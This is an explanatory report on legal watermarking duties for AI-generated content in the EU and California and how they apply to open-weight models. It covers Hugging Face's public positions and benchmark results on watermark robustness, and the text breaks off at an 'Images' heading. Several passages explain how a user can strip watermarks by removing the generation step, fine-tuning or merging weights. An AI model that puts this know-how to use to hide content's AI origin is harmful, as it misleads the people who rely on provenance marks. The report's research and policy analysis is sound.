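# Hugging Face and open-source developers on watermarking duties for open models

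## What does a watermarking duty require, and why are open models a hard case?

AI watermarking places a hidden signal in AI-generated text, images, audio or video so that software can recognise the content as artificial. It is one way to meet a marking duty, a legal requirement that AI-generated content carry a machine-readable sign of its origin. The European Union's marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and California has also enacted one.

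A company that runs its model on its own servers can meet such a duty fairly easily, because everything the model produces passes through the company's software. But anyone can download the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and modify it. "Open-source" is a narrower term, for releases that also share code and data or use an open licence. Developers publish both kinds on hosting platforms, the largest of which is the Hugging Face Hub, run by the company Hugging Face. Some groups, such as the non-profit EleutherAI, train and release open models themselves. Any of these organisations may like watermarking as a technique but oppose a law that requires it, or may build watermarking tools and never comment on the law.

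### Where a mark can go

A watermark is embedded in the content itself through slight changes to pixels, sound samples or the choice of words. Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin attached to a file. The best-known format is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A robust watermark can survive a screenshot, but metadata is lost. Plain text pasted into an email cannot carry metadata. Reading a watermark requires a detector, a program that tests content for that particular watermark, usually with a secret key or a trained classifier. A detector for one company's watermark will normally find nothing in another company's output.

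Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content*, sort the methods by where the mark enters:

- After generation. The model finishes an image or a recording, and a separate program then alters it slightly to add the mark. The model plays no part.
- During generation. The software that picks each output favours some choices over others according to a secret pattern, and the detector looks for that pattern. The weights stay as they were. This is a generation-time watermark.
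- In the weights. The developer trains the model so that its ordinary output already carries the mark, whatever software runs it. This is an in-weights watermark.

Fernandez and colleagues argue that no single watermarking method is best for every use. But when a law requires watermarking, the choice of method also determines who can omit the watermark.

A company might offer an image model through a website and also publish the model's weights openly. On the website, the company runs the model on its own server, adds the watermark, attaches signed metadata, and keeps the detector's key. The user receives a finished file and can attack the watermark only by altering that file. A user who downloads the weights chooses the program that runs the model, and can pick one without a watermarking step or remove the step from one that has it. Signing metadata on users' laptops would also require copying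 the private key to each one, so the key would no longer be private. Only an in-weights watermark comes with the download whether or not the user wants it, and the user may weaken it by training the model further.

### What the EU asks of providers

The EU duty is in Article 50(2) of the 2024 AI Act and applies to providers. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. If the system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text, the provider must ensure that every output carries a machine-readable mark and can be detected as created or altered by AI. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

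The law does not prescribe watermarks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques, alone or in combination. A provider who marks every output but gives nobody the means to detect the marks is in breach. A provider may rely on a mark built in upstream, for example by the developer of the underlying model, but remains responsible for whether it works. The Commission also treats technical feasibility as objective, so it does not depend on what a particular provider can afford. Cost is considered separately, but a volunteer project cannot claim that marking is infeasible merely because the project is small.

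The duty does not cover spellchecking, translation, minor photo correction, or very short outputs such as single words or image captions. The Commission also excludes source code, including comments within it, so the duty barely applies to a model that only writes programs.

Fines for breaching the duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; for small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market from that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that this extension came from a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. Nobody has to mark content that a system generated before August.

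### Why the open-source exemption does not help, and what does

The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover the marking duty. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they fall under the prohibitions of Article 5, the high-risk rules or Article 50, which requires marking. Anyone who places an open-source image generator on the EU market must therefore meet the same marking requirements as the provider of a commercial one.

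Many open developers are spared by a different distinction, between models and AI systems, because Article 50(2) refers only to systems. The European Commission accordingly writes that providers of open-source components, including models, have no obligations under Article 50 so long as the component is not itself an AI system, in whole or in part. It also says that the article does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, though their developers are "encouraged" to add marks at the model level to help those who build on them. For the few general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, marking may also be one of the risk measures that providers must take.

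A developer who uploads only model weights has no marking duty. A company that builds an app around those weights and offers it in the EU is the provider of a system and has the duty. The duty also applies to a company that modifies someone else's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name.

The person with the laptop is harder to classify. The Act's exclusion for purely personal, non-professional use covers only the duties of deployers, those who use a system, and marking is not one of those duties. Under the Act, somebody who assembles a system for their own use could count as its provider. But the Commission's example of in-house use is a company or a public authority, not a hobbyist, and a regulator seems unlikely to check. In practice, the laptop's output will probably go unmarked unless the mark was already in the weights.

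The boundary between model and system is also not always clear. Open releases often bundle weights with code that runs them, and sometimes with a ready-made interface. The Commission's passage on open-source licences gives no example of when such a bundle becomes a system. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

### The measure on open weights that disappeared

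The EU did try to cover models that people run on their own computers. Alongside the guidelines, it commissioned a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the help of the Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 50. Under the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025), published that December, signatories releasing open-weight models or systems were to use "structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training", so that people who built on those models would already have the marking in place. The law firm Cooley, in *EU AI Act* (2025), remarked that the proposal came despite the Act's exemptions for open-weight models.

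The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, dated 10 June 2026, does not contain that measure and softens other demands on model developers.

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in open weights | Signatories "will" add them during training | No such measure |
| Marking by model developers in general | Signatories "will" mark output at the model level before release | Signatories are "encouraged" to watermark at the model level |
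| Detectors from model developers | Signatories "will" provide them before release | Signatories are "encouraged" to provide them before release |
| Removal of marks | Terms, usage policy or documentation must prohibit it | Under an open-source licence, advice in the documentation is enough, and it concerns metadata only |

The verbs matter, because the final Code defines them: "will" marks what a signatory has to do, and "encouraged" marks something purely voluntary.

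The change came in stages. In the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in March, the chairs of the drafting groups explained that they had made any measure that went beyond the Act's obligations voluntary. That draft already only encouraged marking at the model level. The human-rights organisation WITNESS (2026) responded by asking for stronger requirements on open-weight models, without success. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, calls the difference between the first draft and the final text significant, and notes that the final wording fits an article that puts obligations only on systems. This suggests a legal reason for the retreat, but it is an inference, because the chairs' explanation was general and did not single out open weights.

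The drafters also acknowledged a technical weakness. The first draft's glossary states that the security of a structural mark in a downloadable model "is inherently limited", because the watermarking key has to ship with the model, at least implicitly. Anyone who has the weights therefore has, in some form, what they need to work out the mark. The glossary also defined structural marking more loosely, as a watermark embedded during training or inference (running the model), whereas the measure itself accepted only marks in the weights.

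The Code's general advice also moved away from in-weights watermarks. Both drafts listed model training among the points at which a signatory might embed a watermark. The final Code's examples are a watermark added to finished content and one introduced while the model runs, and the Code now uses "model watermarking" to mean the second. It encourages model developers, but does not require them, to make this kind easy to integrate into systems that others build. For an open model, that means a feature in the accompanying software, which the person running the model can switch off.

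Developers who release only a model may sign the Code if they wish, in which case its commitments apply to the model. An open-source developer who supplies a complete system and signs takes on the full set of commitments:

- For images, audio, video and documents, two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.
- For plain text, a watermark only, with an exception for very short passages. Text of more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs one even though detection may be less reliable than in long documents.
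- A detector, free of charge in most cases, although access to the detector for plain text may be limited to vetted experts such as researchers and journalists.

Two provisions of the Code make allowance for openness. Signatories must keep their signing keys confidential except where the setting does not permit it, and the Code gives the example of local deployment, which covers a model running on a laptop. Other signatories must prohibit people from stripping metadata, but an open-source developer only has to alert users to good practice, which leaves the freedoms of the licence intact. The Code also requires watermarks to withstand attacks, such as copying marks, removing them or regenerating the content, but its examples don't include a user turning off the watermarking step before generating anything.

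The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the Code adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Among closed providers, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* confirms that the company has signed. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the company watermarks text and uses C2PA metadata for image files. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed in October with a plan to watermark text and code generated in the EU. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the duty.

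### California's duty on sites that host models

Article 50 puts duties on providers and deployers, and a site that only offers models for download is neither. California has gone further. Its AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, became law in September 2024, and Assembly Bill 853 amended it in October 2025, before it took effect.

The Act's main duty applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and that people in California can access. The provider must put a latent disclosure, a hidden machine-readable mark, in the images, video and audio its system creates. Text is not covered. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the mark must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free detector. AB 853 moved the start date from 1 January 2026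 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's.

One clause in the original Act is awkward for open releases. A covered provider that licenses its system must contractually require licensees to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Common open-source licences let people modify the software for any purpose and don't let the developer revoke the licence on those grounds. Even if a developer could revoke it, copies of the weights on other people's machines would keep working.

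AB 853 then added the duty on hosts. Under the text signed in October 2025, from 1 January 2027 a website or app that lets Californians download the source code or weights of a generative AI system may not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the prescribed disclosures in its output. The Hugging Face Hub fits that description. The prohibition applies whatever the size of the system's developer, so it appears to cover models from small teams that have no duties under the Act themselves. How far it reaches a host with a vast catalogue depends heavily on what that host "knowingly" offers. It is also unclear whether a model complies when its watermark comes from separate software that a downloader can remove.

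## What has Hugging Face said about watermarking, and what has it asked governments for?

Hugging Face has publicly supported watermarking since 2023, in material for developers and in submissions to US agencies. It has said far less about laws that require marking. Its closest comment on such laws is a June 2026 letter, signed with three other organisations, asking California to change one part of its marking law.

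### Support for watermarking as a tool

Hugging Face's fullest statement on watermarking is *AI Watermarking 101*, a guide for developers and general readers that it published on its blog in February 2024. Fake images, videos and recordings of Taylor Swift, Tom Hanks and President Biden had recently been in the news. The company argued that people need ways to identify AI-generated content quickly, because a fake does much of its damage before anyone can correct it. It called watermarking "not foolproof" but potentially a powerful tool against malicious and misleading uses of AI.

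The guide is frank about what openness does to a watermark. Open code lets developers build on each other's ideas and produce better watermarks, but it also helps people who want to defeat them:

- If the code that calls the watermarker is open, removing that step is "trivial".
- If the step cannot be removed but the watermarker's own code is public, an attacker can read it and work out which edits will make the watermark fail.
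- If the detector is public, an attacker can keep editing an image until the detector is no longer confident that it is synthetic.

Hugging Face pointed to two companies that publish some of their code and keep the rest private. Truepic keeps its watermarking code private but publishes a library that anyone can use to verify Content Credentials. Imatag publishes the code that calls its watermarker while an image is being generated, but keeps the watermarker and the detector private. This secrecy makes a watermark harder to study and attack, but it does little to stop a user from skipping the watermarking step. Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, described this problem more than two years before the EU and California duties took effect. It is the main obstacle to applying those duties to downloaded models.

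Hugging Face was more cautious about text than about images. Short passages contain too little text for reliable detection, and detectors can wrongly flag human writing as synthetic. The company noted that OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy, after teachers had used it to judge students' assignments. It also wrote that nobody had yet shown a universal watermark for text to be possible.

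Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, had earlier made a different case for watermarks in an autumn 2023 interview with the technology news site VentureBeat. Researchers at the University of Maryland had just reported breaking every watermark they tested. Mitchell accepted that watermarks may not stop bad actors but called them a "really big deal" for honest users, who want something like a nutrition label on AI content. A record of where an image came from helps establish consent, credit and payment, and helps people understand what went into a model. Mitchell argued that bad actors are a minority of users, and that only a minority of them have the skill to tamper with a watermark.

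The argument works well for voluntary watermarks. People who want to label their images honestly will leave the watermark on, and a good tool built into popular software will reach many of them. The argument is weaker for a legal duty, because honest users need the least compulsion. The point about skill also depends on how the watermark is added. Disturbing a hidden pattern in an image may take expertise, but deleting the line of code that adds a watermark from an open program takes very little. Once one person has published a version without that line, nobody else needs any skill to avoid the watermark.

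Mitchell also saw unusual agreement between people concerned with human values in AI and people concerned with AI safety, who both considered watermarking critical. It had also become part of the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Mitchell did not, however, tell VentureBeat that the law should require watermarks.

### What the company told US agencies in 2024

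In March 2024 Hugging Face sent 20 pages of comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was studying the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The company mentioned watermarking twice, both times in passing.

The first mention is in a comparison of ways to give people access to a model. A company that offers a model as an online service can monitor its use, limit the number of requests and intervene after the model has produced its output, for instance by adding a watermark. For a model that people run themselves, Hugging Face noted only that the developer is less able to monitor its use. The second mention is in a list of research that open weights have helped, which runs from knowledge distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) to watermarking.

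NTIA also asked which safeguards could reduce the risks once weights are widely available. Hugging Face discussed removing personal data before training, training models to behave better, filtering inputs and outputs, and encrypting the weights. It did not suggest watermarks, and it took no position on a marking duty anywhere in the comments.

Some of Hugging Face's general policy principles would be relevant to a watermarking duty. "Effective policy action should target use cases", the company wrote, and provide guidelines for all models, whether or not their weights are available. It said general conditions should treat widely sold and widely shared models similarly, and mandates should depend on what a model is used for and how it is deployed. It also said robust transparency requirements should apply to all commercial products.

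These principles are too broad to show whether Hugging Face supports or opposes a marking duty, and a legislator could base quite different laws on them. The emphasis on uses fits a duty on finished products, as in the EU, better than a duty on weights. Similar treatment is a reason to avoid both stricter rules for open models and exemptions for them. A transparency requirement for commercial products might include a watermark, though Hugging Face was writing there about documentation and disclosure.

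The comments are more concrete about hosting. NTIA asked whether services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should host models that do not meet certain safety standards, and who should set those standards. Hugging Face did not say who should set them, but described its own practices. Developers on the Hub can restrict who downloads a model. Hugging Face requires documentation for anything downloaded more than 10,000 times, and its content guidelines address specific problems, including breaches of consent and models intended to cause harm.

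Elsewhere in the comments, Hugging Face said it had acted to limit the use of models that disproportionately produce harassing text, and of models trained to reproduce people's voices or likenesses without their consent. These judgements depend heavily on what a model is for, how its developers made it and how people are likely to use it. California's later rule for hosts depends on whether a system marks its output, so a host would have to block a harmless image generator if it knew the generator had no watermark.

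In June 2024 Hugging Face commented on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The draft was a companion to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Three staff members signed the comments: Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher; Yacine Jernite, who led work on machine learning and society; and Irene Solaiman, the head of global policy.

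They wrote that watermarking had emerged as a way to verify content but "can be unreliable and not yet tamperproof". As in the blog post, they considered a watermark added during generation more robust than one added afterwards. They described universal watermarking, which would work across models, as an active area of research. In a passage on copyright, they recommended watermarking as one of several "safer deployment practices", along with shortening outputs and filtering out copyrighted text that a model repeats word for word.

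Hugging Face's clearest request about disclosure concerned publishers. Academic bodies already had policies on disclosing AI-edited content, and the company wanted such guidelines extended to content providers and media outlets, "requiring clear labeling of AI-generated content". Such a label is a publisher's notice to readers, whereas a marking duty requires AI providers to supply a machine-readable signal. Someone can consistently support these labels while doubting a marking duty, particularly if they think the signal is unreliable. For model developers, the staff supported a milder measure, in which developers would publish documents disclosing a model's intended uses and listing tools for detecting its output.

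In its comments, Hugging Face asked for firm rules on some matters but used no comparably firm language about watermarks. It recommended requiring developers to state the intended scope and capabilities of their models, and it wrote that systems built solely to create non-consensual content should generally be banned.

### The objection to California's licence clause

By June 2026, California's AI Transparency Act was weeks away from taking effect, and legislators were considering SB 1000, a bill to amend it. Hugging Face joined Mozilla, GitHub and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in a letter about the bill. GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, wrote that the letter sought "targeted amendments" that would keep the bill's transparency objectives.

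The dispute was about licences. The original Act already required providers to revoke the licence of anyone who disabled a system's ability to mark content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) that the bill would give providers 72 hours to respond instead of 96, require them to act only against licensees they could identify, and impose no duty to monitor anyone. The bill would also extend the Act's main duty to all publicly accessible generative AI systems, removing the threshold of one million monthly users. The committee recorded no opposition as of 16 June, about a week before GitHub announced the letter.

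According to GitHub, the coalition objected that open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable. Developers build on each other's code because they know nobody can later withdraw permission. It also considered revocation unnecessary because the law already applies directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. The coalition proposed following the EU's Code of Practice, under which an open-source developer may simply advise users on good practice in the documentation.

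That allowance covers only the removal of metadata, and a developer who signs the Code must still mark the output of their own system. By GitHub's account, the coalition was asking California to change what a licence must say, not to drop the marking duty. The request does not show that the coalition endorsed the law.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences, rejected the coalition's reading in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He argued that none of the generative AI systems in wide public use is free software anyway. Permissive licences such as the MIT licence let distributors add terms, so a company could add the one California wants. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms, already ends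 automatically for anyone who breaks it.

These points answer only part of the objection. A developer can add a revocation term to a permissive release, but people who build on it then lose the permanence the coalition wants to protect. Kühn also relied on a GPL clause that covers conflicts between the law and the licence. By Kühn's own reading, that clause would require everyone in the distribution chain to stop passing the software on. The observation about systems in wide use is weaker when a law has no user threshold, because the law then covers small open releases too.

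WITNESS (2026), which had also asked the EU for stronger rules on open weights, found Kühn's analysis persuasive. In a letter to the bill's author on 17 August, it urged the legislature to keep the licence clause. WITNESS argued that once a licensee has modified a system to remove its marks, terminating the licence is the only way to stop them from operating it unmarked. It also argued that if developers must comply while licensees can ignore the rules, the public will see both marked and unmarked AI content and learn not to rely on marks.

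The coalition and WITNESS disagree about whether the rest of the law applies to the person who removes the mark. The coalition has a good argument for someone who modifies a model and offers it to the public in California, at least if modifying a system counts as producing one. The argument is weaker for a company that modifies a model for its own use and publishes only the images, because the main duty covers publicly accessible systems. Termination could apply to that company if the developer knew about it. An anonymous person with a laptop would probably avoid both the main duty and termination.

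SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. In *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the law removed the user threshold and rewrote the obligations concerning licensees. So small developers whom the 2024 Act left out can now have a marking duty in California if the public there can use their systems.

### Where Hugging Face has taken no public position

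Hugging Face takes no position on compulsory watermarks as such in its comments to NTIA and NIST, and GitHub reports none in its account of the coalition letter. The licence objection is the only specific view on a marking law in these documents.

Hugging Face keeps a public index of its policy papers. The version that runs to March 2026 lists nothing on the EU's marking Code or on the December 2025 proposal that signatories put watermarks into open weights during training, which could have mattered a great deal to developers who use the Hub. The index does list four sets of comments, made between November 2024 and March 2025, on drafts of a different EU code for developers of general-purpose models. In the last of them, Hugging Face welcomed some changes but worried about the treatment of systemic risks and about weaker transparency requirements. The company may still have discussed watermarking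 of open weights in meetings or in submissions that it did not list.

Two entries from 2024 cover related subjects: a February response to NIST on parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including the part on synthetic content, and a December guide to the AI Act for open-source developers. Both predate AB 853 and the first draft of the marking Code, so neither could address them. The company's earlier comments on the AI Act were in a July 2023 joint paper with EleutherAI, GitHub and others. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) introduced that paper.

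The index also lists nothing on AB 853's duty on hosts, which the law firm O'Melveny says begins on 1 January 2027. GitHub did not mention this duty in its account of the coalition letter, although it and Hugging Face are both hosts of that kind. Hugging Face has not explained in any of these papers how it would check the models on the Hub, or whether it would remove those that leave their output unmarked.

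## Can the available tools mark what an open model produces?

Hugging Face's software can watermark text as a model generates it, but only if the person running the model turns this on. An in-weights watermark is part of the model itself, so it comes with the download. In text models it survives compression well, but ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data) can remove most of the signal.

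### Red and green tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a way to hide a signal in those draws in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

1. The software combines a secret key with the token or tokens just before the current position, and uses the result to seed a random-number generator.
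2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. If the green share, γ, is 0.5, half the tokens are green.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token and then draws as usual.

The list of green tokens changes with the context, so readers see nothing odd. Anyone who holds the key can rebuild the list for each position and count the green tokens without the model or the prompt.

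Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's server software for language models, includes this method as an option. Hugging Face's *Generation features* guide covers the version in Transformers, the company's library for loading and running models.

In text written without the key, the share of green tokens should be close to γ, as *BiMark* (2025) explains. The detector compares the actual count with that expectation:

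z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of random variation.

With γ = 0.5, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it has 130, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one unwatermarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. A text of 20 tokens with 13 green ones has the same proportion, 65%, but its z is only 1.3. About one unwatermarked text in eight would have at least that many green tokens, so the detector can't reliably determine whether the text is watermarked.

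A developer can strengthen the signal in short texts with a smaller green list and a larger bonus. But a larger bonus makes the writing worse, because it pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have used.

### SynthID Text

The green-token bonus changes the model's probabilities, but Google DeepMind designed SynthID Text to keep them the same on average. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced SynthID Text's release in version 4.46.0 of Transformers that October. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described the method in *Nature*.

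Each time the model picks a token, SynthID Text combines a list of secret keys with the last few tokens (four in the *Nature* experiments) to produce a random seed. A "g-function" then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking score of 0 or 1 that only someone with the keys can reproduce.

The software then runs a knockout tournament, which Google DeepMind calls tournament sampling. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The token with the higher score in each pair advances, and ties are settled at random. Each new round scores the remaining tokens with a new g-function, and the last token left goes into the text. Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates, so instead of drawing them all, software can calculate how each round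 shifts the probabilities.

Suppose there is one round, and the model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B a probability of 0.2. The software draws two candidates. It gets two As with probability 0.64, two Bs with probability 0.04, and one of each with probability 0.32. B's chance of winning then depends on the scores:

| Scores | When B wins | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Only B scores 1 | At least one candidate is B | 0.36 |
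| Only A scores 1 | Both candidates are B | 0.04 |
| Both score 1 | Both are B, or B wins the tie | 0.20 |
| Both score 0 | Both are B, or B wins the tie | 0.20 |

The four scorings are equally likely, so B's chance averages 0.2, the same as the model's own probability. Someone without the keys therefore sees nothing unusual in how often A and B appear. The keys make it possible to check the scores, and the chosen tokens score 1 in 58% of cases in this example, compared with 50% without the watermark. The detector averages the scores over the whole text and all the rounds, and the small excess becomes clear in a long text.

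The excess shrinks when the model has less choice. If A had a probability of 0.99, the chosen token would score 1 only about 50.5% of the time. For this reason, Hugging Face warns that the watermark is less effective on factual answers, whose wording can't vary as much without losing accuracy. The watermark can survive cropping, a few changed words or mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence score.

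Dathathri and colleagues tested whether the watermark made answers worse in Gemini, Google's chatbot. They sent a random share of live queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, raters showed no significant preference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B, one of Google's open-weight models.

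This is good evidence that an operator loses very little by watermarking. Watermarking also adds only about 0.6% to the time per token on Gemma 7B. But the live test measured quality, and Google runs every server that Gemini uses, so it didn't need to persuade anyone to keep the watermark on.

### An optional setting

To use SynthID Text in Transformers, an operator has to do four things:

- Choose the keys. Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 unique random numbers, stored privately, because anyone who has them may be able to imitate the watermark.
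- Set `ngram_len`, which controls how many tokens each score depends on. The suggested value is 5 and the minimum is 2. A larger value makes the mark easier to detect but more fragile when someone edits the text.
- Pass this configuration to the `generate` call, the command that makes the model write.
- Train a detector on at least 10,000 examples, some with the watermark and some without. Transformers supplies a detector class and a worked example.

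Adding the watermark takes a few lines of code. Building the detector is more work, but a provider with a marking duty in the EU needs one. Operators whose models use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can share one watermark configuration and one detector, provided that the detector is trained on examples from all the models.

None of these steps changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the same model gets it without the watermark. SynthID Text can help a company that builds an app on an open model and wants to comply, but it does not force others who download the model to use it. Hugging Face says the tool is not built to directly stop motivated adversaries. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open-source models that people run in many different places.

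The provider of a closed model can watermark all of its output. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka wondered why it did not do so only for users in the EU, since a watermark added during generation does not require a separate model. He was told that the company cannot know where a text will end up. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot know this either, and has no way to ensure that everything the model generates is watermarked.

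### How long marks in the weights last

The usefulness of the in-weights marks in the EU's first draft Code would have depended on how well they survived the ordinary changes people make to a model after downloading it.

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic study of whether watermarks survive changes to an open model. They put several watermarks into Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and then modified it in common ways, such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and merging, which blends the weights of two models to combine their abilities. They generated 100 passages of 200 tokens from each modified model, using the openings of news-like texts as prompts. They allowed each detector to flag 5% of unwatermarked texts by mistake, so a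 detection rate near 5% is no better than guessing.

In distillation, one of the main watermarking methods, the developer trains the model to imitate a copy that writes with the green-token watermark switched on. GaussMark, another, makes small random changes to some of the existing weights, and its detector looks for their statistical trace in the text. An earlier scheme, which Miranda Christ and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a fixed random bonus or penalty for each token at the model's final layer.

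| Change to the model | Distilled green-token mark | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Merge weighted 70% towards the original | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
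| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Quantization does little damage to watermarks, which is useful because people often quantize a model to fit it on a laptop. Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, also did little damage to the marks tested.

Merging with the unmarked original is a harsher test than most real merges, since users normally have only the marked version. The fine-tuning results are harder to discount. LoRA is a lighter method that trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. After 2,500 steps of LoRA on maths, detection of the distilled mark was still 99%, but the same training on general web text cut it to 52%.

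The maths figures also slightly overstate how well the watermarks hold up, because the test passages were continuations of news-like text. The signal dropped significantly on maths, the subject of the fine-tuning. Someone who adapts a model for a particular job will mostly use it for that job, where the mark is weakest.

Christ and colleagues' scheme did best under merging, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Its mathematical guarantee of robustness depends on assumptions about how people would change the model, which Gloaguen and colleagues consider unrealistic. Popular open models also lack the component the scheme uses, so a developer has to alter the architecture to add it, which is why Gloaguen and colleagues do not count the mark as durable. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) add in *OpenStamp* that the scheme favours the same words in every context, which makes the pattern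 easier to work out.

More training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small older model, by comparing distillation on about 40 million tokens with distillation on about 9 billion. They used a stricter limit of 1% false positives. After 2,500 steps of maths fine-tuning, detection was 48% with the smaller dataset and 81% with the larger. On general web text the gain was smaller, from 47% to 63%. They warn that the extra training would be expensive for full-sized models.

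### Better marks since 2025

Newer methods build durability into the training. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model and the detector's pattern together, so that the pattern is easy for the model to learn. It also trains the model to resist the kind of weight changes that would erase the mark. On Llama 3 8B, with a 5% false-positive rate, its detector caught 57% of marked texts after the model was merged equally with the unmarked original. The best earlier method caught 34%. In a separate test, detection fell to 70% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier results.

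*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) addresses merging. At each training step, the method temporarily blends the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and trains the blend to produce the watermark. With one common merging technique, this improved detection by up to 51 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by 25 on average. It did not noticeably reduce text quality. The training took about six hours on eight high-end GPUs, which many developers can afford, though a volunteer might struggle to.

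Merging matters for a hosting platform because more than 40,000 merged models are public on Hugging Face. But fine-tuning alone still cut watermark detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to 28–40% on other subjects. Merging two fine-tuned versions of a model trained with the new method recovered some of that loss.

Bakshi and colleagues' OpenStamp edits only the model's final layer, so that the model favours a different green list depending on the meaning of the text so far. The detector then measures how much more likely a text is under the marked model than under the unmarked original. Detection stayed at 100% after quantization. After Bakshi and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions, detection was still 100% on news-like text but about 70% on answers to instructions, with 1% false positives. Christ and colleagues' older scheme did about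 as well on those answers, at 71%.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard later tested OpenStamp in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026) and got worse results. They used passages of 64 tokens, which contain less evidence than the 200-token passages in the original experiments. Detection was between 85.6% and 94.8% after quantization or pruning, but a modest 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text reduced it to 28.8% on Llama 2 7B and 11.6% on Mistral 7B.

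The studies use different models, text lengths and false-positive limits, so their percentages cannot be directly compared. In all of them, though, fine-tuning seriously weakens the watermarks. The effect on writing quality now looks like a smaller problem, because *MarkTune* (2025), which refines GaussMark, comes close to generation-time watermarks in both quality and detection.

Two practical limits would remain even if a mark lasted. OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original weights private, so it can't help with a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Each detector also recognises only its own model. When Xue and colleagues watermarked three models separately, each detector flagged 91–92% of its own model's texts and around 1% of the others'. This works well for developers who want to identify their own model's output, but someone with a text of unknown origin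 would have to try one developer's detector after another.

### Images

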